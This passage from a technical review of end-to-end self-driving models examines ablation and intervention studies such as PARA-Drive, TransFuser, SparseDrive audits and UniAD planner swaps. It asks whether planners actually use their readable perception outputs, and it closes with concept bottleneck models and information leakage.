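| Source of scene information | Decoded output | Latent queries |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.97%, 1.10 m | 0.14%, 0.54 m |
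| Mapping | 1.22%, 1.59 m | 0.20%, 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85%, 3.26 m | 0.38%, 0.78 m |

With the command but no scene information, the planner collided in 5.88% of plans and had an average error of 4.66 metres. With motion queries, it did about as well as the improved baseline, which also had the BEV features. With boxes, which are the decoded output of the motion module, it collided seven times as often as with queries. Nearly all of the difference came late in the plan. Neither version collided at one second, but at three seconds the collision rates were 3.94% with boxes and 0.46% with queries.

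The comparison is harsher than a test of a readable interface alone, because a planner that receives only boxes has no lanes or road edges, whereas the planner in a modular stack gets both boxes and a map. Weng and colleagues did not report a version that combined decoded boxes, map and occupancy. That version might have closed much of the gap.

In the latent column, a planner that received only map queries hit other road users in 0.20% of cases, the same rate as AD-MLP, the small network with no perception. The map queries may contain information about vehicles, since they draw on the same BEV features. They may also contain information about the car's own speed, which is often enough to score well on nuScenes. In either case, a query's name doesn't reliably indicate what information the planner gets from it.

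### Task ablations on TransFuser

All of PARA-Drive's results are open-loop, so the older CARLA literature is more useful for closed-loop evidence on tasks. The TransFuser network combines camera and lidar data and has four extra training tasks: estimating depth, labelling image regions, predicting a map, and detecting vehicles. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) removed these tasks in *TransFuser* and had the retrained models drive on Longest6, a set of routes about 1.5 kilometres long with very dense traffic.

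They report a driving score, averaged over the routes:

driving score = percentage of route completed × infraction score

The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision, red-light violation or similar error.

| Extra tasks trained | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 78.2% | 0.58 |
| All except depth | 56.2 | 91.8% | 0.61 |
| All except image labels | 53.8 | 88.4% | 0.61 |
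| All except the map | 51.0 | 89.5% | 0.58 |
| All except vehicle detection | 53.4 | 88.5% | 0.60 |
| All four, worst training run | 49.5 | 90.7% | 0.55 |
| All four, best training run | 56.7 | 92.3% | 0.62 |

The last two rows make this table more informative than most. Chitta and colleagues trained the full model three times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of the training data, and tested each trained model three times. The three averages were 49.5, 51.6 and 56.7. With the same training data and routes, individual test runs ranged from 44.2 to 59.8.

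Every model that lost one task scored within the range of the full model's runs, and the one without vehicle detection scored slightly above the full model's mean of 52.6. These results give no reason to think that any one of the four tasks matters by itself, though the variation between runs could easily hide an effect of a few points. Removing all four tasks lowered the score to 8.3 points below the full model's mean and 5.2 below its worst run. This is probably a real loss, but three runs are too few to estimate the spread well.

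Unexpectedly, the loss came from route completion, which fell by more than 12 percentage points without any extra tasks. The infraction score was 0.58, in the middle of the full model's range. The main change was that the model got stuck or lost more often. Because it covered less distance, it had fewer chances to collide, so its infractions per kilometre may have been somewhat worse than the score of 0.58 indicates.

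The full model's scores match those from tests in which a hand-written safety rule checked a rectangular zone for lidar returns throughout the drive. Applying this rule all the time, rather than only when the car was creeping forward after a stop, raised the first trained model's driving score from 42.5 to 49.5. If the rule was also on for the ablated models, it may have prevented some of the collisions that poorer detection would otherwise have caused.

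### An accurate map beside a wrong path

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) looked more closely at how TransFuser uses what it has learned. They trained each variant three times, tested each trained model three times on 16 routes in towns held out of training, and reported the spread between training runs.

In one night scene, TransFuser's map of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path cut across a bend into the opposing lane. Training the network to map the road had not taught the planner to stay on it. The planner had instead learned to steer towards target points, which the navigation system places in the middle of the lane about every 30 metres. This works well when the next point is close but badly when it lies beyond a bend, as it did here. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version that received only commands such as "turn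 right", and it completed 56% of the route on average, compared with 84% with target points.

They traced the problem to how features reach the planner. TransFuser averages its feature grid into a single vector, which keeps a good deal of information about what is in the scene but loses much of the information about where it is. The mapping head reads the grid before this averaging, so it can draw an accurate map that the planner can't make use of. They replaced the averaging with attention, which lets the planner pick out features by location:

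| How features reach the planner | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the grid | 39 ± 9 | 84% ± 7 | 1.04 |
| Attention to the grid | 43 ± 6 | 93% ± 3 | 0.55 |

The overall score rose by less than the spread between runs, so the increase alone would be weak evidence. But collisions with fixed objects fell by almost half. In CARLA these objects stand outside the lanes, so this number depends directly on whether the car stays in its lane.

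Both versions had the labels and the readable map, but they differed in how much of that information the planner could use. An assessor who checked only the map's accuracy would have had no warning of the path into oncoming traffic.

### UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer in closed loop

Bench2Drive is a newer CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes, five for each of 44 kinds of scenario. Its success rate is the share of routes that a model completes in time and without any infraction. UniAD and VAD are the two models best known for their readable outputs. Jia and colleagues report that UniAD succeeded on 16.4% of routes and VAD on 15.0%. On routes that require emergency braking, which resemble the case of the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, UniAD succeeded on 24% and VAD on 16%.

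Newer models do far better. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UniTeD*, report a success rate of 70.0% for their own model and 69.1% for HiP-AD. In both models, perception and planning queries exchange information throughout the decoder. TF++, a descendant of TransFuser, reached 67.3%. In the version that Jaeger and colleagues describe, the planner reads the feature grid and runs in parallel with the perception heads. TF++ was trained on a larger dataset, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a planner can drive well without using the perception heads' readable outputs.

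DriveTransformer tests tasks and connections more directly, in closed loop. Its model has queries for road users, map elements and the car itself. At every layer, these queries exchange information with each other, gather features from the cameras and draw on queries from earlier frames. Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time, retrained the model and tested each version on ten routes, because testing on all 220 can take days.

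| Model | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Trained on planning alone | 54.2 | 2 of 10 |
| No exchange between queries | 52.4 | 2 of 10 |
| No queries from earlier frames | 56.2 | 2 of 10 |
| No access to camera features | 8.4 | 0 of 10 |

The full model scored 60.5, 59.2 and 59.0 on three seeds. If the other models vary as little, both the tasks and the exchange between queries help. But the researchers ran several seeds only for the full model, and the table shows its best result. The success rates add almost no evidence, since each difference among the first four rows amounts to a single route.

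Cutting the exchange between queries lowered DriveTransformer's score by 8.1 points, although PARA-Drive found that links are unnecessary. The two planners have different information left when these connections are removed. PARA-Drive's planner can still use BEV features shaped by detection, mapping and occupancy labels. DriveTransformer has no BEV features, so without the exchange its planner has to infer the scene from camera features. The cut was also broader than removing one link to the planner, because it stopped road users' queries from exchanging information with each other and with the map.

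### Link ablations on NAVSIM

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It simulates the car following its plan for four seconds, while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. The score, out of 100, multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions and for leaving the drivable area by a weighted average of scores for progress, time to collision and comfort.

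*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that receives image features, BEV features and features of other road users. It also uses the decoded positions of those road users to calculate how far each is from the points on a candidate path, so part of a readable output reaches the planner. The full model scored 90.2. It scored 89.7 without the image features, 89.1 without the BEV features, and 89.4 without the features and positions of other road users.

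When the planner was retrained without direct information about other road users, its score fell by only 0.8 points, so it evidently gets much of that information elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that each source helps. For an assessor, the small size of each drop matters more, because it suggests that no single source is a bottleneck in the retrained models. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so the order of the three drops means little.

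Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect when they moved perception and planning into a single decoder. The NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 88.5 with a standard planner, and from 86.7 to 89.5 with one that generates paths by removing noise step by step. The comparison may not isolate the effect of the links, because a single decoder changes much else in the network. One of the separate models has exactly the same component scores as Hydra-MDP++, a different published model in the same paper. That could be a coincidence, but it leaves doubt about whether all the results come from retraining one network.

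### Perception outputs as training targets

Some recent work uses the readable outputs more actively during training. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* that recorded human driving is a noisy training signal, because drivers drift within their lane for reasons that don't appear in the network's input. They trained the planner of a model similar to VAD partly on the model's own perception results.

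They made three changes. Where the human path ran close to the centre of a lane that the model had detected, they moved the target path onto that centreline. They trained the planner to choose between the current lane and its neighbours. They also penalised plans that overlap the predicted future boxes of other road users:

penalty = Σₜ max(0, β − distance between the car and the other road user at time t)

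The sum covers the moments at which the boxes overlap, and β is a distance that the engineers choose. On the merging and overtaking routes of Bench2Drive, which make up more than half of the benchmark, the results were:

| Training of the planner | L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | 0.87 m | 14.9% |
| With centreline targets | 0.78 m | 25.4% |
| With centreline targets and lane choice | 0.75 m | 34.1% |
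| With all three changes | 0.77 m | 54.2% |
| Imitation with the overlap penalty only | 0.90 m | 15.8% |
| The three changes without imitation | 2.89 m | 33.4% |

The overlap penalty added 20 points with the lane-based changes in place and about one point without them. Huang and colleagues suggest that a planner with only the penalty becomes too cautious to overtake. They don't report repeat runs, but the rise from 14.9% to 54.2% is far larger than the variation between runs in the studies that measured it. Across the whole benchmark, the full method succeeded on 48.6% of routes.

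This kind of training should make the plan and the displayed boxes agree more often, which makes a box more informative about what the car will do. But if the model fails to detect a pedestrian during training, there is no predicted box and so no penalty for driving through the person. UniAD's training penalty doesn't have this gap because it uses human-labelled boxes. Once training is over, the penalty no longer acts on the plan, so a network that has learned to avoid predicted boxes can still plan a path through one in an unfamiliar scene.

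*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the planner learn by trial and error in a simulation without images. The car and other road users start from recorded positions, and the other road users then follow paths that the model predicts. The planner loses 50 points for hitting a pedestrian and 30 for hitting a vehicle. If the model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will wait behind the van, the simulation can reward the car for driving on. An additional reward for staying close to the recorded human driving reduces this risk if the human slowed down. On Bench2Drive, the method's driving score was about 10% higher than that of an earlier trial-and-error method.

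### Models trained without perception labels

Other researchers drop the perception labels. Labels are expensive, and a planner that drives well without them can learn from far more recordings. BEV-Planner, which Li and colleagues built for their study of ego status, has no detection, mapping or forecasting tasks. In the nuScenes comparison by Jia and colleagues, its average L2 distance was 0.57 metres without ego status, compared with 0.76 for UniAD and 0.72 for VAD.

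Later models replace the labels with another training signal. Gao and colleagues mention the latent world model, in which a network learns by predicting how its own latent features will change. Engineers can check the prediction against the features the network computes from the next camera frames, so nobody has to draw boxes around objects. Guan and colleagues list LAW among the models that plan from a latent representation of the world, and describe World4Drive as planning without perception annotations.

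The closed-loop ablations suggest that removing the labels lowers scores moderately. TransFuser lost about 8 points without its four extra tasks, and DriveTransformer lost about 6 when trained on planning alone. Neither study gave the model a replacement training signal, and both used the same driving data with and without labels. They don't measure the different trade-off facing a company that has thousands of times more unlabelled driving data than labelled.

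Losing readable outputs may matter more to an assessor than losing a few points of driving score. A model with no detection head produces no boxes that an assessor could view, log or compare with the plan. Such models also weaken a common argument for intermediate outputs, that a network must identify objects explicitly to plan around them. The label-free versions of TransFuser and DriveTransformer avoided at least some obstacles, so their features contained some useful information about those obstacles.

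### Where open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

Researchers can use Bench2Drive to compare the two kinds of test on the same models. The L2 distance here is an average over two seconds. TCP-traj is a simpler model that produces no map of the road, as Jaeger and colleagues note of the TCP family. Engineers trained the first of its two versions to copy the internal features of an expert driving program.

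| Model | L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 m | 35.0% |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 16.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' full method | 0.77 m | 48.6% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 15.0% |
| TCP-traj, copying an expert | 1.70 m | 30.0% |
| TCP-traj, without the expert | 1.96 m | 20.5% |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 0.0% |

L2 distance correctly identifies AD-MLP as the worst model but is a poor guide to the others. TCP-traj with the expert was more than twice as far from the recorded path as UniAD but succeeded on nearly twice as many routes. The model that Huang and colleagues trained without imitation had an error of 2.89 metres but more than double the success rate of the one trained on imitation alone.

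These reversals occur because L2 distance counts any departure from the recorded driver's position as an error, even if the departure is safer. Braking a second earlier than the driver did, for example, soon puts the car several metres behind. Errors also accumulate in closed loop, so a steering bias that adds only a few centimetres to the L2 distance can eventually put the car in the wrong lane.

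PARA-Drive's results need the same caution. Closed-loop tests on TransFuser and DriveTransformer give some support to the finding that the tasks help. The finding that the links are unnecessary lacks comparable support, and the DriveTransformer result suggests the opposite. Weng and colleagues name the open-loop setting as a limitation. Until someone tests their variants in closed loop, the finding about the links applies only to predicting what a human driver did next on nuScenes.

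### Checklist for reading an ablation table

- Find out whether the researchers removed a task or a link. A drop after removing a task shows that the task helped training. A drop after removing a link shows that the retrained planner could not fully replace what the link supplied. To find out whether a finished planner uses an output, someone has to change that output in the finished model.
- Check that every row had the same compute: the same driving data, starting weights, number of training passes, model size and training schedule. Any hand-written safety rule should be on for all the rows or off for all of them.
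- Look for the same set of random seeds in every row, with the spread reported. If only the full model has repeat runs, use its spread as a rough minimum for the uncertainty in the other rows. On TransFuser, changing nothing but the seed moved the average driving score by 7 points. On a ten-route test, one route changes the success rate by 10 points.
- Look for separate safety metrics, with collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, and departures from the lane, each given per kilometre in closed loop. A combined driving score can fall because the car got stuck, and it can stay level while one kind of collision becomes more common and another less so.

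## Changing a trained model to see whether the plan moves

To find out whether the planner in a trained model uses an output, an assessor has to intervene by changing something inside the model and seeing whether the planned path moves.

Probing is easier than changing the model and can be mistaken for the same test. Researchers train a small classifier to read a fact, such as a pedestrian's position, from the latent features. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain the fact, but the planner may not use it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which examines networks that solve routing problems, draws this distinction and recommends replacing the features to test whether the network uses them. A detection head is much like a probe, so an accurate box doesn't show whether the planner uses the object's position.

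### The procedure

The assessor first chooses what to change. In the example of the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van, an image editor can erase the pedestrian from the camera images. This affects every later stage, so a shift in the plan shows that the car responds to the pedestrian but not which route the information took through the model. Changing the pedestrian's query tests the route through the detector. To test whether the planner uses the decoded box, which is the output people can read, the assessor has to change the box and leave the query as it was.

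The next choice is the replacement value. Zeros are the simplest, but the planner may never have received an all-zero query in training, so its response may have nothing to do with the pedestrian. The average of many queries is usually less extreme, but it may not resemble a real query either. A query from a matching scene without the pedestrian is better. For decoded boxes, *EMPERROR* (2024) provides a generative model that imitates a particular detector's errors, including duplicate boxes and errors that affect groups of objects together. A planner trained by imitation behaved unsafely when given these errors, even when they were minor and plausible.

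The assessor then reruns the planner and measures how far the path has moved. If pₜ is the planned position at step t, pₜ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the position planned without object i, and the plan has T steps:

influence of object i = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖pₜ − pₜ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾‖

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) uses an average distance of this kind to measure how much each object affects the plan in Autoware, a modular driving stack.

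Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and plans to brake at 7 m/s² for the pedestrian. It would stop after 14 metres. With nobody there, it would plan to be 42 metres ahead after three seconds. The two paths are 12.5 metres apart on average over six half-second steps. If removing the pedestrian's query moves the plan by only ten centimetres, the query did not cause the braking.

Any change to a network's internals may disturb the plan a little, so the assessor also needs controls. These are changes of the same kind that should not matter, such as removing the query of a parked car far behind. Over many scenes, the pedestrian's effect on the plan should be well outside the spread of the controls' effects.

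Removing objects one at a time can miss a real dependence. If a pedestrian and a stopped car both block the lane, the self-driving car still brakes when either one is removed, so the measured influence of each is near zero. The Autoware study avoids this by starting from an empty scene and adding each object alone. This is harder with an end-to-end model, because its planner may never have been trained on a scene with no other road users.

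### Blank images and false speeds

The best-known intervention on a model with readable outputs changes its inputs. Li and colleagues altered either the camera images or the reported speed given to a trained VAD model whose planner receives ego status.

| Change to the input | L2 distance | Collision rate | Road-edge collisions | Detection score | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
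| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 | 13.0 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Half the true speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 | 47.0 |

With blank images, the detection and mapping scores fell to zero, yet the average plan moved only nine centimetres further from the human driver's path. Collisions rose by about a dozen frames in a test of 6,000. Li and colleagues also report a version of VAD with normal images but no ego status in the planner, which had an L2 distance of 0.72 metres and a collision rate of 0.54%. By these measures, a planner given its speed but blank images did at least as well as one given normal images but not its speed.

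For most of nuScenes, then, correct boxes and an accurate map are not necessary for VAD's plan to score well.

An assessor wants to know how far the plan moved from its original position, so a test of dependence should report that shift. This test instead compares each plan with the human driver's path. A plan can move a long way and end up equally far from the human path on the other side. Based on the two average errors, the mean shift could be anything from 0.09 metres, their difference, to 0.83 metres, their sum.

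The speed results also need care, because a planner should respond to the car's speed. A car moving at half the speed covers less ground in the next second, so even a sound planner would plan a shorter path, which would be further from the recorded one. The figures are consistent with this. When Li and colleagues set the speed to zero, the error was 6.16 metres, about twice the error at half speed, so the length of the plan was roughly proportional to the reported speed. It is more troubling that the images did so little to correct the plan, since successive camera frames contain evidence of the car's real speed.

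### The ego-status shortcut

Li and colleagues attribute the result to the data. They classify 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving, where the car's current speed and direction are good predictors of its next three seconds. A rule that continues straight at the current speed has an average L2 distance of 0.83 metres, better than the 1.03 metres of a version of UniAD without ego status.

A network learns this shortcut early in training. Once speed and acceleration account for most of the planning error, little error remains to train the planner to use the images. Li and colleagues saw this in their own BEV-Planner. When the model received ego status, its error fell very quickly during training and its BEV features were active mainly beside and behind the car, whereas without ego status they were active mainly ahead of it.

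The shortcut is an example of causal confusion, a problem in imitation learning in which a network learns to act on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine illustrated it in 2019 with a brake-indicator light, which is on whenever the human driver is braking. A network can therefore imitate the recordings well by braking when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until something else makes the car brake.

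Ego status can work like that light. In a recording of the street with the van, the car's acceleration changes a moment after the human driver starts to brake, and a planner can score well by continuing to slow down. In closed loop, no human has started braking, so the planner has no slowdown to continue. In 2026, Guan and colleagues still list excessive reliance on ego state among the risks of joint training.

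VAD's planner still seems to make some use of its cameras. With blank images, the rate of collisions with the road edge rose by half, from 2.47% to 3.71%, and at three seconds from 5.06% to 7.73%. Speed and turning rate are little help in predicting where the road bends next. The blinded planner also received the command to turn left or right, which would have kept some of its turns roughly plausible.

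Averages hide such effects because turns make up only about 13% of the test set. If the increases in L2 distance and collision rate came entirely from turns, they would be about 0.7 metres and 1.6 percentage points there. Li and colleagues don't report the blank-image test separately for turns and straight roads, but they do so for a comparison of retrained models. In that comparison, adding a mapping task to BEV-Planner cut collisions in turns from 2.25% to 0.78% and raised them on straight roads from 0.40% to 0.91%. An assessor should ask for separate blank-image results for turns, junctions and emergency braking, because the safety argument depends on the planner using the cameras in those cases.

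### An object-by-object audit of SparseDrive

Blanking every image can't show which objects a plan depends on. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed objects one at a time from SparseDrive, an end-to-end model introduced in *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024). SparseDrive stores a latent feature vector and a separate box for each road user instead of a BEV grid, and its planner uses the 50 most confident detections.

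For each frame, Guo and colleagues ran the detector once and saved the results. They then set one road user's feature vector to zeros, reran only the planning part, and measured the relative change in the plan. They also gave every road user a score for whether it could physically matter:

relevance = detection confidence × max(path overlap, urgency) × class weight

Path overlap measures how much the object, or its expected movement, overlaps the corridor ahead of the car. Urgency rises as the time to collision falls, and the class weight is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. An object counts as relevant at a score of 0.6 or more and as irrelevant below 0.2.

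The audit covered 81 frames and 4,016 object queries. Removing a relevant object changed the plan by 0.046 on average, about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one (0.005). This is fairly good evidence that SparseDrive's planner uses its object queries and mostly responds to the relevant ones. The team has not yet done a comparable audit of UniAD or VAD.

Guo and colleagues also found that the most influential irrelevant object in a frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant object. They take this as a sign of causal confusion in particular frames. This exaggerates the problem because it compares a maximum with a mean. Their breakdown of the audit implies about 40 irrelevant objects per frame and only 64 relevant ones in all 81 frames. Among 40 mostly small effects, the largest will often be sizeable even if the planner is sound.

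The rule for flagging objects has a similar weakness. It divides each object's influence by the largest influence in the same frame, so on a nearly empty road some harmless object always gets the maximum score, however little it changes the plan. The sample is also narrow, since 81 frames is roughly two 20-second nuScenes scenes.

The relevance score would mislead an assessor in the van case. A pedestrian standing still at the kerb, outside the corridor, scores close to zero. A careful driver slows for that person, but the audit would count the same caution in a planner as a fault. If the pedestrian is half hidden and the detector's confidence is 0.4, the score can't exceed 0.4 times the class weight, even after the person steps into the road.

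Guo and colleagues then removed all the flagged objects and ran the planner again. The L2 distance rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate from zero to 0.08%. They conclude that open-loop scores barely change when the planner relies on different things, which agrees with the blank-image test. But both scores got slightly worse, so they are no evidence that the planner drives better without the flagged objects. A stability index improved from 0.887 to 0.896. On real frames, Guo and colleagues chose the test objects for this index using the same relevance score they used to choose which objects to remove, and they acknowledge that the index gives an upper bound.

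The paper's strongest results come from a mock planner rather than SparseDrive. Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a planner with two deliberate faults: it braked for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards when it was sunny. The audit found 89% of the faulty dependences, with 95% precision. In one scene, removing three roadside objects lengthened the plan from 23.0 to 35.9 metres. These results show that the method can find planted faults involving static roadside objects, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how many such faults a real planner has.

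### What zeroing a query leaves open

SparseDrive's planner responded when Guo and colleagues zeroed the feature vector in its object queries. This is a weaker finding than a response to the displayed boxes would be, because zeroing the vector also removes any information the box leaves out. The box is stored separately and apparently stayed in place. They did not test moving a box while leaving the vector unchanged, which would have isolated the effect of the readable output.

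Zeros may also be unlike any input the planner was trained on. Zeroing most irrelevant objects has little effect on the plan, which suggests that a row of zeros doesn't disturb it by itself. This check is incomplete because the planner probably gives more weight to a car directly ahead than to one parked behind, so an unnatural value for the car ahead will disturb the plan more. Repeating the audit with an average query, or one from a similar scene, would show how much of the 0.046 comes from the zeros.

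The size of the shift in the plan can also be misleading. SparseDrive rejects candidate paths that collide with a road user's forecast path, then picks its plan from the rest. A tiny change to the model can therefore switch the plan to a different candidate, while a large one may leave the choice unchanged.

An audit that works by removing detected objects can't test the effect of an object the detector missed. Sun and colleagues initialize the car's own feature vector from the front camera's features, partly to give the planner information about obstacles that the detector can't find. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the car brakes anyway, the audit won't link the braking to any object. If the car fails to brake, the audit won't reveal the fault. To cover these cases, an assessor has to use human labels to choose where to change the images or the shared features.

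### Editing a forecast inside the model

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, changed what a model predicted about another vehicle without removing that vehicle from the scene. They tested three models that take in lists of road users and map data instead of camera images. One learned by imitation, one learned by trial and error, and the third, SMART, forecasts the movements of many vehicles together.

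They first trained probes to read a vehicle's future position, one to four seconds ahead, from its latent vector. Each probe yields a direction in the latent space for every possible position. To change the forecast, they added the average direction for a chosen position to the vehicle's vector:

new vector = old vector + α × average direction for the chosen position

Here α sets the strength of the change. Most of the changes moved the forecast into the car's own path, and 34 corrected a mistaken forecast. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model that learned by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART.

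This comes closer than CADET to what an assessor wants, because the edit's meaning is clear and the replacement stays nearer to real values. The plan changed in about 60% of cases, which supports the claim that forecasts influence the plan in these models. The remaining 40% are hard to interpret because the probes divide the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide, so the plan could shift by several metres without appearing to change.

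Jeon and colleagues also read the car's plan with a probe, so the result concerns what the later features contain, and the car's actual driving might differ. As a control, they wrote in a random position. In some examples the plan stayed the same, and in others it became erratic, which suggests that a large enough change in any direction can disturb it.

In another test they removed all other vehicles from the scene. The models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should have been easier. An empty scene is unlike the training data of a network that learned from busy roads, which complicates any influence measure that uses an empty scene as its baseline.

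### Editing images and internal features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that takes one front camera, the route command and four seconds of the car's past motion, and produces no boxes or map. They used an image-editing model to make realistic changes to the scene while keeping the command and past motion fixed. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. So a planner can take the car's past motion as an input and still respond to camera input.

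They also measured how much each input contributes to the variation in the planner's internal features. The image accounted for 14.3% by itself and a further 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The command and past motion accounted for the remaining 67%. These shares depend on the inputs the researchers chose to combine (9,000 images, three commands and only two motion histories), so they don't transfer to ordinary driving.

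To isolate individual features, Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a latent vector as a combination of separate features, only a few of them active at once. People can often name what such a feature responds to. Some responded to edits that added stop signs, red lights or pedestrians. When the researchers amplified these features directly, braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time (chance would be about half). The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17. An assessor who knows that a feature becomes active at a stop sign can therefore infer very little about whether it makes the car brake.

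Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied the same technique to GTRS, a model that scores many candidate paths on separate criteria such as collisions, traffic lights and progress. They replaced one feature at a time with its average over the dataset instead of zero. Features that respond to a car ahead affected the collision scores, as they should, and had a stronger effect for paths that would hit the car. They also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network has learned that a close car in front often means a junction. This would be causal confusion again, and the model could fail at a red light with no car waiting.

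In a second model, iPad, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features, so a safety argument that cites the rear camera would have no support from this planner.

The autoencoder is an imperfect tool, however, because inserting it into GTRS makes the planner work from a reconstruction of its own features. The driving score ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 across the tested sizes of one type of autoencoder. An assessor who finds a dependence this way should confirm it in the unmodified model.

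*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) applies a related method to UniAD and two similar models, producing maps that trace the plan back to the six camera images. These maps may help predict errors, but they don't link the plan to the boxes the model produces in between.

### Replacing the planner and keeping the perception

The largest intervention on UniAD replaces its planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) froze UniAD's perception and connected sixteen textbook planners to its decoded outputs. These planners use explicit rules to search for a path and a speed. They received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts, vehicle occupancy and road area, plus ego status and the route command, but no other map and no latent features.

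Look tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic images from recorded drives and inserts other cars. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. There was no gain against cars that steered towards the vehicle, because UniAD didn't forecast the turn.

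UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 131 of these the best textbook planner also hit a car, so the fault could lie in the perception network or the planner. In another 31 the textbook planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. That attribution is reasonable but not certain, because the two planners shared a perception network but not its inputs. Once their paths diverged, the cameras recorded different images and the network produced different boxes.

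Look's result extends Ljungbergh and colleagues' finding from a crude braking rule to complete planners. The same intermediate outputs would be much stronger evidence about the plan with a textbook planner, as in a modular stack, than they are with UniAD's own planner.

Generated videos show the same kind of mismatch. *Challenger* (2025) adds aggressive vehicles to recorded scenes and runs UniAD and SparseDrive on the result. A manual review of some of the failures found cases where the model forecast the other vehicles reasonably well but still planned an unsafe path. In one, SparseDrive planned a left turn while forecasting that another vehicle would overtake on the left. These failures were selected, so they don't show how often the mismatch occurs, but anyone comparing the forecast with the plan could have seen the conflict before the crash.

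### The missing test of the box

None of these studies changes a decoded box in a camera-based model while holding its query fixed. In UniAD this would be a modest experiment. The assessor would take scenes with a stopped car ahead in which the model plans to brake, switch off the occupancy step, and make three separate changes:

| Change | What a shift in the plan would mean |
|---|---|
| Move the car's decoded position two metres sideways before it enters MotionFormer | The plan depends on part of the readable box |
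| Replace the car's track query with one from a similar scene without the car | The plan depends on the detector's latent result |
| Replace the BEV features where the car stands, leaving the saved queries and positions alone | The plan depends on information that comes straight from the grid |

The occupancy step can be used to check the test harness. With the step switched back on, adding a block of occupied cells just to one side of the planned path should move the plan away from them, because the step's formula requires it. If the plan doesn't move, the harness isn't connected properly and the other results are invalid.

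## Information that bypasses the named outputs

Even if the missing experiment showed that moving a box changes the plan, the planner could still be using information that no box expresses, and a safety argument based on the boxes would miss it. Researchers call this leakage. They have studied it mostly outside driving, in image classifiers, and found it even though those classifiers were designed to prevent it.

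### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. A concept network g turns an image x into scores for a fixed list of concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour". A decision network f then works from those scores and receives nothing else:

decision = f(g(x))

An assessor would benefit if the planner received only named outputs, such as "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, moving left", and no latent features. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, makes the strong claim that the final module has access only to the predefined concepts, so people can assess whether a decision follows human reasoning.

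Engineers can train the two networks in three ways. In independent training, g learns to match human concept labels, and f learns to make decisions from those labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising decision error + λ × concept error, the same kind of weighted sum that end-to-end driving models use.

Koh and colleagues compared these methods on two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee x-rays, labeled with ten clinical concepts and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The second, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 attributes.

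| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts from a separate head | 0.425 | 16.2% |

A person can correct a concept and watch the decision change. A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" is only an artefact can overwrite that score, and f computes a new grade. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

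The separate-head network in the last row has the lowest error on birds, but its decision doesn't pass through the concept scores, so correcting those scores doesn't change the decision. PARA-Drive has the same layout.

### How a concept score carries extra facts

A concept score can usually be any number between 0 and 1. People read anything above 0.5 as "yes", but f receives the number itself.

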